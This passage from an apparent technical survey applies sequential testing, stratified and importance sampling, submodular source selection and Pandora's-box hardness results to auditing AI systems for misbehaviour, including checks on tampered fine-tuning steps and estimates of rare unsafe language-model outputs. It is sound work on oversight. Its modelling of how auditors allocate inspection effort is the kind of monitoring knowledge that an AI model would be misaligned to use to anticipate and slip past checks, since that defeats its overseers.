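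A Bayesian auditor can stop as soon as the evidence looks damning without biasing the result. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, explains that the stopping rule multiplies the probability of the data by the same factor under every hypothesis, so it cancels out of the comparison. Wald's test also allows for stopping early, because an innocent system's likelihood ratio has at most a 1 in 18 chance of ever reaching 18, however long the auditor reads. But an auditor that repeats an ordinary fixed-sample test after every record will raise its rate of false convictions well above 5%. None of these methods works if the auditor's calculation omits some of the records it has read.

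### Choosing which kind of test to run next

The auditor may be able to check records in more than one way. Suppose it can search a record for admissions of wrongdoing or run a broad automatic screen over it, and the two take equal effort:

| Test | Flags if guilty | Flags if innocent | Information if guilty | Information if innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for admissions | 50% | 5% | 0.83 | 0.49 |
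| Broad screen | 95% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.83 |

The last two columns give the *Kullback–Leibler information*, which is the average amount by which one result moves the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in the right direction. If θ is the true state, φ is an alternative and e is the test, it is

I(θ, φ, e) = Σₓ P(x | θ, e) log [ P(x | θ, e) / P(x | φ, e) ],

where the sum runs over the possible results x. The search is better at confirming guilt because innocent systems rarely trigger it, while the screen is better at confirming innocence because guilty systems rarely pass it. An auditor that currently thinks guilt more likely should therefore search for admissions, and one that thinks innocence more likely should run the screen.

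Chernoff proposed this rule in 1959, in a form that covers any number of hypotheses. After each result, the auditor finds the state θ that best explains the evidence so far. It then chooses the test, or random mixture of tests, that maximises the smallest value of I(θ, φ, e) over all states φ in which a different decision would be right. If tests differ in cost, it uses information per unit of cost instead. It stops once the likelihood ratio of θ to every such φ reaches roughly 1/c, where c is the cost of a test as a fraction of the loss from a wrong decision.

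The mix of tests matters when no single test can rule out every alternative. Suppose an auditor thinks a company is honest, but there could be fraud in purchasing or in payroll. Each purchasing check provides 0.6 units of information against purchasing fraud, each payroll check provides 0.2 units against payroll fraud, and neither helps with the other kind. The auditor should make a quarter of the checks in purchasing and three quarters in payroll, which gives an average of 0.15 units per check against each kind of fraud. Payroll gets more checks because payroll fraud is harder to rule out. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) describes this average as the value of a zero-sum game in which the auditor picks the tests and an opponent picks the alternative those tests are worst at ruling out.

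The rule is *asymptotically optimal*. As c shrinks towards zero, its expected total loss approaches c log(1/c)/I(θ), where I(θ) is the value of the game. Any rule that does better in one state of the world must do worse by an order of magnitude in another. Chernoff first proved this for finitely many possible states, and Albert (1961) extended it to infinitely many in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*.

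This guarantee is for very long investigations, and Chernoff calls the approach very coarse for samples of moderate size. Even when a wrong decision is a thousand times as bad as having to run one more test, log(1/c) is only about 7, so a few wasted tests can matter as much as the term that the theorem makes optimal. The waste tends to come early, because the rule relies on a best guess based on two results as fully as one based on two hundred. Chernoff reports that Meeter, Pirie and Blot simulated two problems: finding the odd coin in a group and matching three populations to three known averages. In these simulations, a rule by Box and Hill, which chooses tests by roughly how much they should reduce uncertainty, beat Chernoff's rule at error rates of about 5%, although it is not asymptotically optimal in general.

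The rule has other limits:

- It assumes that the auditor knows how likely each result is under each hypothesis, as *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression* (2020) points out.
- The original proof assumes that every test can distinguish every pair of hypotheses, which fails in the accounting example. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) removes this condition by having the agent pick a test at random now and then.
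- Finding the best mixture can itself take too much computation in large problems, according to *Information-Directed Random Walk for Rare Event Detection in Hierarchical Processes* (2016). Some problems have an easier solution. For locating an anomaly among several processes, *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) gives a simple rule with no randomness that is also asymptotically optimal and does better in finite samples.
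- The guarantee breaks down when the hypotheses touch. If the auditor must decide whether the rate of violations is above or below 1%, the available information falls to zero as the true rate approaches 1%. Later versions avoid this by assuming a range of rates for which either decision is acceptable.

### What a clean sample shows

An auditor that reads 300 records at random and finds no violations can put an upper limit of about 1% on the violation rate, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were p, the probability of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 0.049 at a rate of 1% and lower at higher rates. After n clean records, the limit is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that n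 is above 30.

In a pile of 10,000 records, a 1% limit on the violation rate still allows about a hundred violations. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean records. The limit also applies only to violations the auditor would recognise. If the auditor notices half of the violations it reads, the limit on the true rate after 300 clean records is 2%.

Using an upper limit as an estimate can also lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper 95% limits may backfire in decision calculations, even though people choose them to be careful. If the auditor initially considers every rate equally likely, its expected rate after 300 clean records is 1/302, or 0.33%. Using the upper limit of 1% instead would triple the expected harm in the calculation, and might lead the auditor to hold a system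 that it should release. The expected rate also depends on the prior. Another common "uninformative" prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, leads to an expected rate of 0.17%. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a prior based on what the auditor knows.

The caution also builds up when an auditor combines several limits, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes. Suppose an auditor reads 300 records from each of ten equally large departments, and all are clean. Averaging the departments' separate limits gives a limit of 1% for the whole company, but pooling the 3,000 records gives 0.1%.

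### Dividing the sample between piles

Auditors often have a rough idea of where the violations are. Suppose an automatic filter has flagged 1,000 of the 10,000 records. The auditor expects violations in 10% of the flagged records and 0.1% of the 9,000 routine ones, or 109 violations in all. The auditor wants to estimate the total as accurately as possible.

Let pile h hold a share W of all the records, and let S be the standard deviation of a single record in it, which is √(p(1 − p)) when a fraction p are violations. If the auditor reads n records from each pile at random, the part of the variance of its estimate that depends on the sample sizes is

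Σ W²S²/n,

with W, S and n taking their own values in each pile. One more record from a pile lowers the variance by about W²S²/n². If a record there costs c, the reduction per unit of cost is W²S²/(n²c). At the best split this must be equal across the piles, because otherwise the auditor could improve the estimate by moving some effort to the pile with the higher figure. So

n is proportional to W × S / √c.

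Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. In the example, the figure is about 284 for the routine pile (9,000 × 0.0316) and 300 for the flagged pile (1,000 × 0.3). If the records take equal effort to read, the auditor should split its sample almost equally, although one pile is nine times the size of the other. If flagged records took four times as long to read, the flagged pile's figure would fall to 150 and its records would make up about a third of the sample.

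With 300 records from each pile, the estimate of the total is typically off by about 22 violations. With a simple random sample of 600 from all the records, it is typically off by about 41, and the auditor would have to read about 1,860 records sampled this way to match the accuracy of the split sample.

The best split depends on rates that the auditor has only guessed. If the routine rate were 1%, three quarters of the sample should come from the routine pile, but an auditor that guessed zero would read nothing there and never discover its mistake. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a paper on checking datasets for wrong labels, handles this by choosing the pile for each reading partly in proportion to the number of unread records and partly by the Neyman rule. The method updates its estimates of the spread as it goes, and stops when a running margin of error becomes narrow enough. This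 margin, called a *confidence sequence*, remains valid whenever the auditor chooses to stop.

Even a good split leaves the auditor fairly uncertain about the routine pile. A sample of 300 routine records will contain no violations about three times in four. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 1% for the violation rate, or about 90 violations in the pile, when the auditor expected 9. An auditor that mainly wants to rule out a hidden problem in that pile should read more routine records than the Neyman rule recommends.

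### Finding cases and estimating rates

If the auditor only wants to find violations, it should read flagged records. Reading 600 of them would uncover about 60 violations, compared with about 30 from the equal split and 6 or 7 from a simple random sample. This follows from the ratio rule, because a flagged record has a much higher chance of containing a violation per unit of effort.

But the auditor could not infer the overall rate from the 60 violations. One in ten of the records it read would be bad, far above the true rate of about 1.1%. Assuming that the routine pile is clean would not fix this, because the auditor would find the same 60 whether that pile held nine violations or nine hundred.

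The auditor can still favour flagged records if it selects at random within each pile and keeps track of the probabilities. In the equal split, each flagged record has a 300/1,000 chance of selection and each routine record has a 300/9,000 chance. The auditor counts each violation it finds as 1 divided by that record's chance of selection, so a flagged violation counts as 3.33 and a routine one as 30. If it finds 30 flagged violations and no routine ones, it estimates a total of 100. If it also found one routine violation, the estimate would rise to 130.

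These weights make the estimate correct on average. A violation with selection probability π adds 1/π to the total with probability π and nothing otherwise, so it adds exactly 1 on average. The weighting works only if every record has some chance of selection and the auditor fixes that chance before reading the record. *Finite-sample certification of coverage regret for budgeted document selection* (2026) goes further and requires the auditor to set a rate for each pile before the audit starts. An auditor that picks files on a hunch doesn't know their selection probabilities, so it can use what it finds as leads but should keep those findings out of the estimate. Random selection also makes the inspection harder to anticipate, which helps when the auditee can respond.

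How much effort this saves depends on how well the flags identify tampered steps. *ReplayAudit* (2026) considers a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a language model and wants to check the work by re-running some of the recorded training steps. In a test with 1,000 steps, 150 of them flagged, uniform sampling needed 108 to 900 checks, depending on how many steps had been tampered with. Sampling the flagged steps more heavily needed only 18 to 168. But when the tampering left no trace that the flags could pick up, this method needed 2% to 58% more checks than uniform sampling.

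The savings are also largest when violations are rare. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines piles with unequal selection probabilities to measure how often image classifiers make mistakes. With 100 images checked, the method was up to nine times as efficient as random sampling on a task with few errors. With 200 images checked, it was only about 1.6 times as efficient on a task with an error rate of about 19%.

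### Estimating rare failures of AI models

Developers of language models have a similar problem, but their pile is every response a model might give. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a one-in-a-million failure could happen thousands of times daily. Estimating the rate of even a one-in-100,000 failure by direct sampling may take about a million responses, nearly all of them harmless.

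Their method shifts effort towards worrying responses before they are complete. Suppose a developer starts 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them partway. Five look as though they may be going wrong. The developer drops some of the 95 harmless-looking ones at random and copies the worrying ones, so that there are 50 of each. To compensate, the developer gives each harmless-looking response a weight of 0.95/50 = 0.019 and each worrying one a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001. The model then continues all 100. If ten of the worrying responses fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.001 = 1%. The developer can repeat the process at later checkpoints.

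Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the developer sorts the responses, though poor sorting makes it less precise. They sort by the model's internal activity, which can contain early signs that a response will be unsafe, so this version of the method suits a developer with full access to the model better than an outside auditor.

For even rarer failures, a method may find no examples and report a rate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps, just as a one-in-a-million event might be split into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method searches a statistical model of the network's internal activity instead of real inputs, so any mismatch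 between the two biases the result. In experiments on small models with one, two and four layers, it usually beat the strongest alternative when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. The alternative tended to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates were treated as much worse. An auditor deciding whether to release a system therefore has to know how harmful each kind of error would be before choosing an estimator.

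Another approach is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each query in a limited test set is to produce a bad response, then uses the pattern among the riskiest queries to forecast the worst cases among many more. The forecasts can cover more queries than anyone could test directly, but they assume that the pattern continues and that the test queries resemble the ones real users will send. The paper suggests drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release.

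*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *exploration*, which is finding out what rare failures look like, from *estimation*, which is working out how often they happen. A developer that wants examples to help it fix a fault can search for them as aggressively as it likes, but it needs the sampling weights to estimate how often users will encounter the fault.

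## Sources that overlap or only make sense together

As we have seen, log A may not be worth opening once the auditor has read a confession in self-report B. In other cases one source makes another more valuable, as when a key makes an encrypted file readable. In both cases, the auditor can't rank its sources once and work down the list.

### How one finding changes the value of the next source

Suppose the three sources in the release-or-hold example are independent given guilt. This means that once we know whether the system misbehaved, the contents of one source tell us nothing more about the contents of the others. Log A has the highest net value, so an auditor that follows the myopic rule opens it first and then stops. A better plan is to read the self-report first and open log A only if there is no confession:

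| Part of the expected total | Log A only | Self-report B, then log A if B is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading B | 0 | 1 |
| Reading A | 10 | 9.4 |
| Holding an innocent system | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Releasing a guilty system | 2 | 1.4 |
| Total | 14.4 | 14.2 |

Reading the self-report takes 1 unit of effort. On average, it saves 0.6 by sparing the auditor from reading the log and another 0.6 by catching guilty systems that the log would have missed. Every other plan for these three sources has a total of at least 14.2.

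Log A is worth 15.6 at the start. After a confession it is worth nothing, because the auditor will hold the system whatever the log contains. After a self-report with no confession, the probability of guilt falls from 0.2 to about 0.15 and the log is worth 10.9, only slightly more than the effort of reading it. If the log took 11 units to read, the auditor should then release the system without reading it.

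Summary C was worth 2.4 at the start, but it is worth nothing after a silent self-report. An alarm in the summary would then raise the probability of guilt from 0.15 to only 0.21, and the auditor holds the system only if that probability is above 0.23. The auditor would therefore release the system whatever the summary contained.

These results depend on whether the sources fail on the same systems, as well as how often each one fails. If every guilty system that confesses would also have triggered an alarm in log A, the self-report catches nothing that the log would miss. The two-step plan then has a total of 14.8, and the auditor should go straight to the log. If instead all the guilty systems that log A misses confess, the total for the two-step plan falls to 12.8. Each source has the same detection and false-alarm rates in both cases, so an auditor that knows only those rates can't tell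 which plan is better.

### Diminishing returns and the greedy rule

With independence given guilt, log A is worth 15.6 alone and the self-report 6, but together they are worth only 16.2. The self-report adds 6 to nothing and 0.6 to the log. Mathematicians call a measure of value f *submodular* if it always has diminishing returns like these. For any set of sources S, any larger set T that contains S, and any source x outside T,

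f(S and x) − f(S) ≥ f(T and x) − f(T).

Submodularity limits how badly a simple rule can do. Suppose every source takes the same effort and the auditor can open k of them. The *greedy rule* repeatedly adds the source that increases f the most. It can miss the best set. For example, say there are twelve accounts, and one report covers accounts 1 to 6, a second covers 7 to 12 and a third covers 3 to 9. An auditor that can read two reports should read the first and second, which cover all twelve accounts. The greedy rule starts with the third, because it covers seven accounts, and ends up with only ten.

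In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. They assumed that f is submodular, starts at zero and never falls when the auditor adds a source. Let OPT be the value of the best set of k sources, and let g be the gap between OPT and the value the greedy rule has achieved so far.

1. If the auditor added all k sources in the best set to what it already has, it would reach at least OPT, so together they would close the gap.
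2. Because returns diminish, the separate gains from adding each of these sources now sum to at least g. At least one source therefore adds g/k or more.
3. The greedy rule picks a source that adds at least as much, so each pick shrinks the gap to at most (1 − 1/k) of its previous size.
4. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT, which is always below OPT/e.

For two sources, this guarantees 75% of the best value, and for three it guarantees about 70%.

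Krause and Guestrin (2005, online 2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, apply this theorem to *information gain*, the expected reduction in entropy. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p, it is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certain and highest when p is one half.

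Krause and Guestrin prove that information gain is submodular if the sources are independent given the hidden facts. The gain from a new source is the uncertainty about its contents, given what the auditor has already read, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the auditor also knew the hidden facts. On average, the first part can't grow as the auditor reads more. The second part is noise, which stays the same because of the independence assumption, so the gain can't grow on average either. They also show that no efficient method can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the largest possible gain, unless P = NP.

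### When sources take different amounts of effort

The obvious adaptation of the greedy rule, picking the source with the highest gain per unit of effort, can leave too little of a hard budget for a better source, as it did when the auditor had 10 units. Suppose the auditor has 100 units and can choose between a source that takes 1 unit and is worth 2 and a source that takes 100 units and is worth 100. The ratio rule picks the first source, which leaves too little effort for the second, so the auditor gets only 2% of the value available. If the budget and the second source's effort and value all grow in proportion, the percentage gets as close to zero as we like.

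One repair is to compare the set chosen by the ratio rule with the best single source that fits the budget, and take the better of the two. When the ratio rule first selects a source that would exceed the budget, that source and the set chosen up to that point are together worth at least 1 − 1/e of the best value. Each fits the budget separately, so the better one is worth at least half of that, or about 32% of the best value. Krause and Guestrin mention a simple algorithm with the same guarantee.

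The auditor can recover the full 63% by starting from each affordable set of three sources in turn, completing it by the ratio rule, and keeping the best result. This takes far more planning, because a hundred sources can produce up to 161,700 starting sets.

### Choosing the next source after seeing the last

The earlier greedy guarantee applies to an auditor that chooses all its sources in advance. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends it to an auditor that sees each finding before choosing the next source. A problem is *adaptive submodular* if the expected gain from an unopened source never rises, whatever the auditor finds elsewhere. If opening more sources also never reduces the expected value, an auditor that always opens the source with the highest expected gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the value of the best adaptive plan with the same number of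 inspections. If it can open twice as many sources as the best plan, the guarantee rises to 86%.

This condition is much stricter than ordinary submodularity. In the release-or-hold example, the decision value of a set of sources is submodular if the auditor chooses the set in advance. But the example is not adaptive submodular, because an alarm in summary C raises the value of log A from 15.6 to 16.9. The alarm raises the probability of guilt to 0.27, close to the point where the auditor is indifferent between holding and releasing.

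A search that works by elimination does qualify. The auditor has a list of possible explanations, each source definitely rules out some of them, and the score is the total prior probability of the explanations eliminated. Choosing each source after seeing the earlier findings can greatly reduce the number of inspections needed. Suppose somebody corrupted a database on an unknown day, and there are 1,000 daily backups. The auditor can find the day in about ten inspections by opening the middle backup and then repeatedly halving the remaining period. An auditor that had to choose the backups in advance would need all 1,000 to be sure of finding it. Adapting helps much less in some other problems. For example, if sensors fail independently and the aim is to cover as much as possible, the best fixed selection is worth at least 1 − 1/e as much as the best adaptive plan.

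An auditor with little computation to spare may not be able to find the best next source. Golovin and Krause show that if it always finds one with at least half of the highest expected gain, it still gets at least 39% of the best plan's value. The same guarantee holds when the auditor's probabilities are somewhat wrong, as long as its choices still meet this standard.

The other result reduces the calculation needed to choose a source. When gains can only fall, a source's old score is an upper limit on its current one. So the auditor can recalculate the top score on its list and, if that score still exceeds the old scores below it, open that source without recalculating the rest. In Golovin and Krause's experiments on choosing sensors, this made planning about 3.5 to 7 times faster with 46 temperature sensors and 30 to 38 times faster with 357 traffic sensors.

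### Sources that are worthless apart

Some sources are useful only in combination. For example, an auditor may want to know whether two independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, differ (their *exclusive-or*). Seeing either bit alone leaves the answer at fifty-fifty, but seeing both reveals it. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) uses this as its basic example of *complements*, sources that become more valuable as the auditor sees more of the others. Its basic example of *substitutes* is two identical copies of the answer, where the second copy adds nothing.

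An encrypted file and its key can work this way. Suppose a file contains one bit that records whether the system misbehaved, and a random key determines whether encryption flips that bit. Without the key, the encrypted bit is as random as a coin toss. If the file and the key each take 3 units to obtain, the auditor can learn the truth with 6 units, while the best plan without them has a total of 14.2. But each has a net value of −3 on its own, so an auditor following the myopic rule never opens either.

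Information gain does no better here, because neither bit alone reduces uncertainty about guilt. The guarantee for information gain doesn't apply either, because the two sources are not independent given guilt. Once guilt is known, the key determines the encrypted bit.

Less extreme cases are common. In Chen and Waggoner's example, a commuter wants to know whether it will rain. Temperature and dew point may each be a weak guide, but rain is much more likely when the two are close. Similarly, a ledger of payments and a list of approvals may each look normal until an auditor compares them and finds a payment that nobody approved.

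Two documents can also overlap in one respect and complete each other in another. Suppose two reports each name the manager responsible for a project and each contain a different half of a password. If learning the name is worth 3 and learning the password is worth 2, whichever report is read first is worth 3 and the other adds 2, so the reports are substitutes. If the name is worth 2 and the password 3, the first is worth 2 and the other adds 3, so they are complements. Because the same reports can be either, depending on the stakes, Chen and Waggoner define both terms relative to a particular decision. They also find that, apart from trivial cases, there are generally no sources that are substitutes for every possible decision.

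If the auditor knows which sources belong together, it can treat them as one source and add up the effort needed to inspect them. The file and key become a source that takes 6 units to inspect and is worth 20. If the auditor doesn't know, finding valuable combinations can take a prohibitive amount of computation. Checking every pair among a hundred sources means evaluating 4,950 combinations, and this would still miss a file whose key was split between two other documents.

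### Stopping too early

A myopic rule can stop too early even when the sources are independent given guilt, as it did for the auditor that had read four ordinary records. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives a simpler case. An agent faces a question whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and it has two tests that are each right three quarters of the time. It gains 1 for a correct answer, loses 3 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it declines to answer.

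After one test, answering is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0, which is no better than declining. With two tests, the agent answers only if they agree. Both are right with probability 9/16 and both are wrong with probability 1/16, so the pair is worth 9/16 − 3/16 = 3/8. A single test has no decision value, but the second test adds 3/8. Information gain behaves quite differently:

| | Added by the first test | Added by the second test |
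|---|---|---|
| Decision value | 0 | 0.375 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.189 | 0.143 |

Krause and Guestrin explain that an agent may need several observations before it is convinced to change its action. Decision value is therefore not submodular in general, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection does not apply to it. If two tests are useful only together and each takes even a little effort, an agent following the myopic rule, which values each test on its own, would run neither.

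A source can also be worth opening because it helps the auditor decide whether to open another. As Tuisov notes, a step can have no myopic value and still make valuable later steps possible. After a silent self-report, summary C can't change the auditor's decision by itself, but it can show whether log A is worth reading. If the summary took 1 unit to read instead of 3, the best plan would be to read it after a silent self-report and open log A only if the summary contained an alarm. The auditor would avoid reading the log in 57% of these cases, and the total for the whole plan would fall from 14.2 to 13.4. A myopic score would give the summary zero even if reading it took no effort at all. (At its actual cost of 3, using it in this way brings the total to 15.3, so the auditor is right to leave it closed.)

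An auditor therefore needs a better reason to stop than the fact that no single source has positive net value. One safe test compares the value of perfect information with the effort of inspecting further. After a silent self-report and a clean log A, the probability of guilt is 0.019 and the expected loss from releasing the system is 1.9, so even a perfect source would be worth only 1.9. The summary takes 3 units to read, so no further inspection can be worthwhile. When this test doesn't justify stopping, the auditor may still be right to stop, but has to consider combinations of sources to find out.

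### Entropy or decision value

Information gain and decision value are the same kind of calculation applied to different curves. For each probability of guilt p, the auditor can plot its expected loss if it stops and makes the best decision. In the release-or-hold example, this is

R(p) = min { 100p, 30(1 − p) }.

The curve is two straight lines that meet at p = 3/13. A source's decision value is the curve's height at the current probability minus its average height at the probabilities the auditor might hold after reading the source. Replacing R(p) with the entropy curve gives information gain. Chen and Waggoner show that every decision problem has such a curve, that it never bends upwards, and that every curve that never bends upwards corresponds to some decision problem.

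The entropy curve corresponds to a decision in which the auditor reports a probability and is scored by *logarithmic loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The auditor does best by reporting its actual belief, and its expected loss is then the entropy of that belief. Tuisov proves that, under logarithmic loss, a source's information gain therefore equals its myopic decision value. An auditor scored this way can use information gain without approximation.

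An auditor that must release or hold a system has a curve with straight sections. A source has no decision value if every possible finding from it leaves the auditor's belief on the same straight section. The entropy curve bends everywhere, so any source that could change the auditor's belief has a positive information gain, and the auditor can't use information gain to decide when to stop. For example, after a silent self-report, summary C still supplies 0.015 bits of information about guilt, only a fifth less than at the start, although its decision value has fallen to zero.

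Choosing by information gain can also favor the wrong source. Suppose 15% of innocent systems can produce a certain certificate and no guilty system can. If the system produces it, the auditor releases the system. If not, the probability of guilt rises from 0.2 to 0.227, still below the threshold for holding, so the auditor releases the system anyway. The certificate has no decision value, but it supplies 0.041 bits of information, more than twice as much as summary C supplies at the start. Information gain would therefore rank the certificate above summary C, which is worth 2.4.

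The earlier example of the unimportant coin-flip shows that choosing sources by information gain can be arbitrarily bad, even when the sources take equal effort. Tuisov points out that measuring only information about which final decision is best doesn't help. The best decision in that example is the correct pair of answers, and the coin-flip still gives more information about that pair.

A still cruder score is the unpredictability of a source's contents, which favours noisy sources whether or not they are relevant to the question. Krause and Guestrin compared this score with information gain for choosing temperature sensors in a research laboratory. Five sensors chosen by information gain predicted temperatures across the laboratory more accurately than as many as 20 chosen by unpredictability. Choosing by unpredictability tended to pick sensors at the edges, where much of their range was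 wasted. On traffic data from 77 detector stations in the San Francisco Bay Area, choosing the most unpredictable stations produced slightly less information gain than choosing at random.

Information gain still has an advantage when a decision needs several pieces of evidence. In the example with two tests, it gives the first test a positive score, while myopic decision value gives no reason to take it. An auditor can use information gain to propose a group of sources, then calculate the group's decision value before inspecting any of them. The two tests together are worth 0.375, so the agent should plan to take both if their combined cost is lower.

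## Why the best inspection plan can be too hard to compute

When sources overlap, an auditor that wants the best plan has to consider combinations of sources, and the number of plans grows very quickly. A plan for n sources either stops at once or opens one of the n sources, then follows one plan for the remaining sources if there is an alarm and another if there isn't. So if there are N plans for n − 1 sources, there are 1 + nN² plans for n sources. This gives the earlier count of 244 plans for three sources, and about 5 × 10²³ for six.

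Solving the equation for V(h) avoids most of this work, because it takes only one calculation for each state of the auditor's evidence. Each source can be unopened, opened with an alarm or opened without one, which makes 3ⁿ states. Ten sources have 59,049 states, which a laptop can handle, but thirty have about 200 trillion.

These numbers don't prove the problem is hard, because there may be a shortcut. Weitzman's rule, for example, finds the best plan for thirty independent boxes with only thirty small calculations. To show that a shortcut is unlikely, computer scientists compare a problem with others that nobody has managed to solve quickly.

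### NP, #P and NP^PP

An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can answer.

NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. One example is the Partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with the same total. For the list 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, it is easy to check that 6 + 9 equals 3 + 5 + 7. Finding a split is harder, because fifty numbers can be split in about 560 trillion ways. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, though nobody has proved it.

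#P (pronounced "sharp P") contains counting problems, such as how many equal splits a list has. An auditor faces a similar task when it values a group of sources, because it has to add up over everything that it might find in them.

Problems in the class NP^PP combine choosing with counting. Krause and Guestrin give the example of a logical formula with 2n true-or-false variables, where the problem is to decide whether the first n can be set so that most settings of the other n make the formula true. Choosing sources has the same form, because the auditor must find a good selection and can judge each one only by weighing all its possible findings. Researchers believe the hardest problems in this class are much harder than NP-complete ones.

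### When the auditor can choose without looking

Weitzman's rule assumes that Pandora must open a box before she can take its prize. But a company can hire a supplier without evaluating it first. Chawla, Christou and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing Pandora's Boxes*, give an example in which this freedom reverses the best order. Here it is as a choice between two suppliers, with all the amounts multiplied by 40:

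| Supplier | Value if good | Probability of being good | Cost of evaluation | Mean value | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.25 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| B | 80 | 0.25 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

A bad supplier is worth nothing. If the company has to evaluate a supplier before hiring it, the company should start with B, which has the higher reservation value. Starting with B is worth 14.5, while starting with A is worth 13.5.

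If the company can hire without evaluating, it should start with A, hiring A if A is good and otherwise hiring B unevaluated. This plan is worth −4 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 21. Starting with B and falling back on A is worth −10 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5. B is the better fallback because it has the higher mean, and leaving it until last saves the cost of evaluating it.

The reservation value fails here because it is based on a single action, opening the box. As Scully and Terenin explain, the agent can now either open a closed box or take it unopened, and the better choice may depend on the state of the other boxes.

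Suppose the company can also evaluate a third supplier, C, for free, and C is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing. If C is worth nothing, the company should evaluate A next, as before. If C is worth 20, B is no longer a better fallback than C. The company should then evaluate B next, because doing so is worth 25.75, compared with 24.75 for A. The best order for evaluating A and B therefore depends on what C is worth.

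Making some options harder to inspect can also make the company less willing to inspect another. Suppose one supplier is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing, and nine others are each worth 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. If the company cannot evaluate the nine, it should pay at most 0.5 to evaluate the first, because hiring that supplier unevaluated is already worth 10 on average, and the alternative if it proves worthless is an unevaluated supplier worth only 1 on average. If the company can evaluate the nine for free and finds one worth 10, it should pay up to 5, because it can hire that one if the first proves worthless.

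Even so, the best plan has a fairly simple form. In *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, Beyhaghi and Cai (2022) prove that some optimal plan always uses at most two fixed orders and switches between them at most once. The agent opens boxes in the first order until it finds a large enough prize, then follows Weitzman's rule for the rest. If it never finds one, it takes a particular box unopened. Given the first order, a fast algorithm calculates when to switch and what the plan is worth, so the problem is in NP.

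The hard part is finding the first order. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that this is NP-hard even if every prize is 0, ½ or 1. They turn any Partition problem into a set of boxes, one of which has a high reservation value but is expensive to open. The agent would like to leave this box until last and take it unopened, but if another box contains a prize of ½, the agent should open this one next. They set the costs and probabilities so that the best order divides the numbers in the Partition problem as evenly as possible. A fast algorithm for finding the best order would therefore solve Partition too. A fast algorithm does exist if every prize is 0 or 1.

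### Good plans that are easier to find

An agent can avoid much of this difficulty by accepting a plan slightly worse than the best one. Both papers give a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*, a method that gets within any chosen percentage of the best value in time that grows no faster than a power of n. That power can increase quickly as the permitted error shrinks, so a scheme that is fast in theory may be impractical for an error of 1%.

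Much simpler methods also have guarantees. An agent could follow Weitzman's plan, or it could take the box with the highest mean without opening it. The better of these two options is worth at least half as much as the best plan. If the agent follows the best plan but takes nothing whenever that plan would take an unopened box, it obeys Weitzman's original rules, so the result is worth no more than his plan. This change loses at most the highest mean. The best plan is therefore worth at most the sum of the two simple options, so the better of them is worth at least half of it. In the example with suppliers A and B, hiring B immediately is worth 20, which is 95% of the best value.

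Beyhaghi and Cai prove that the best plan in a slightly larger set is worth at least 80% of the optimal value. The set contains Weitzman's original plan and one plan for each of the n boxes. In each of these n plans, the agent never opens the chosen box, treats its mean as a prize already in hand, and applies Weitzman's rule to the others. The agent calculates the value of all n + 1 plans and uses the best. With suppliers A and B, leaving B unopened gives the optimal 21. With all three suppliers, the best of these plans is worth 21.25, about 91% of the optimal 23.375.

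In *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection*, Scully and Doval (2024) give the first guarantees for agents that can skip inspections and must select a combination of items instead of one.

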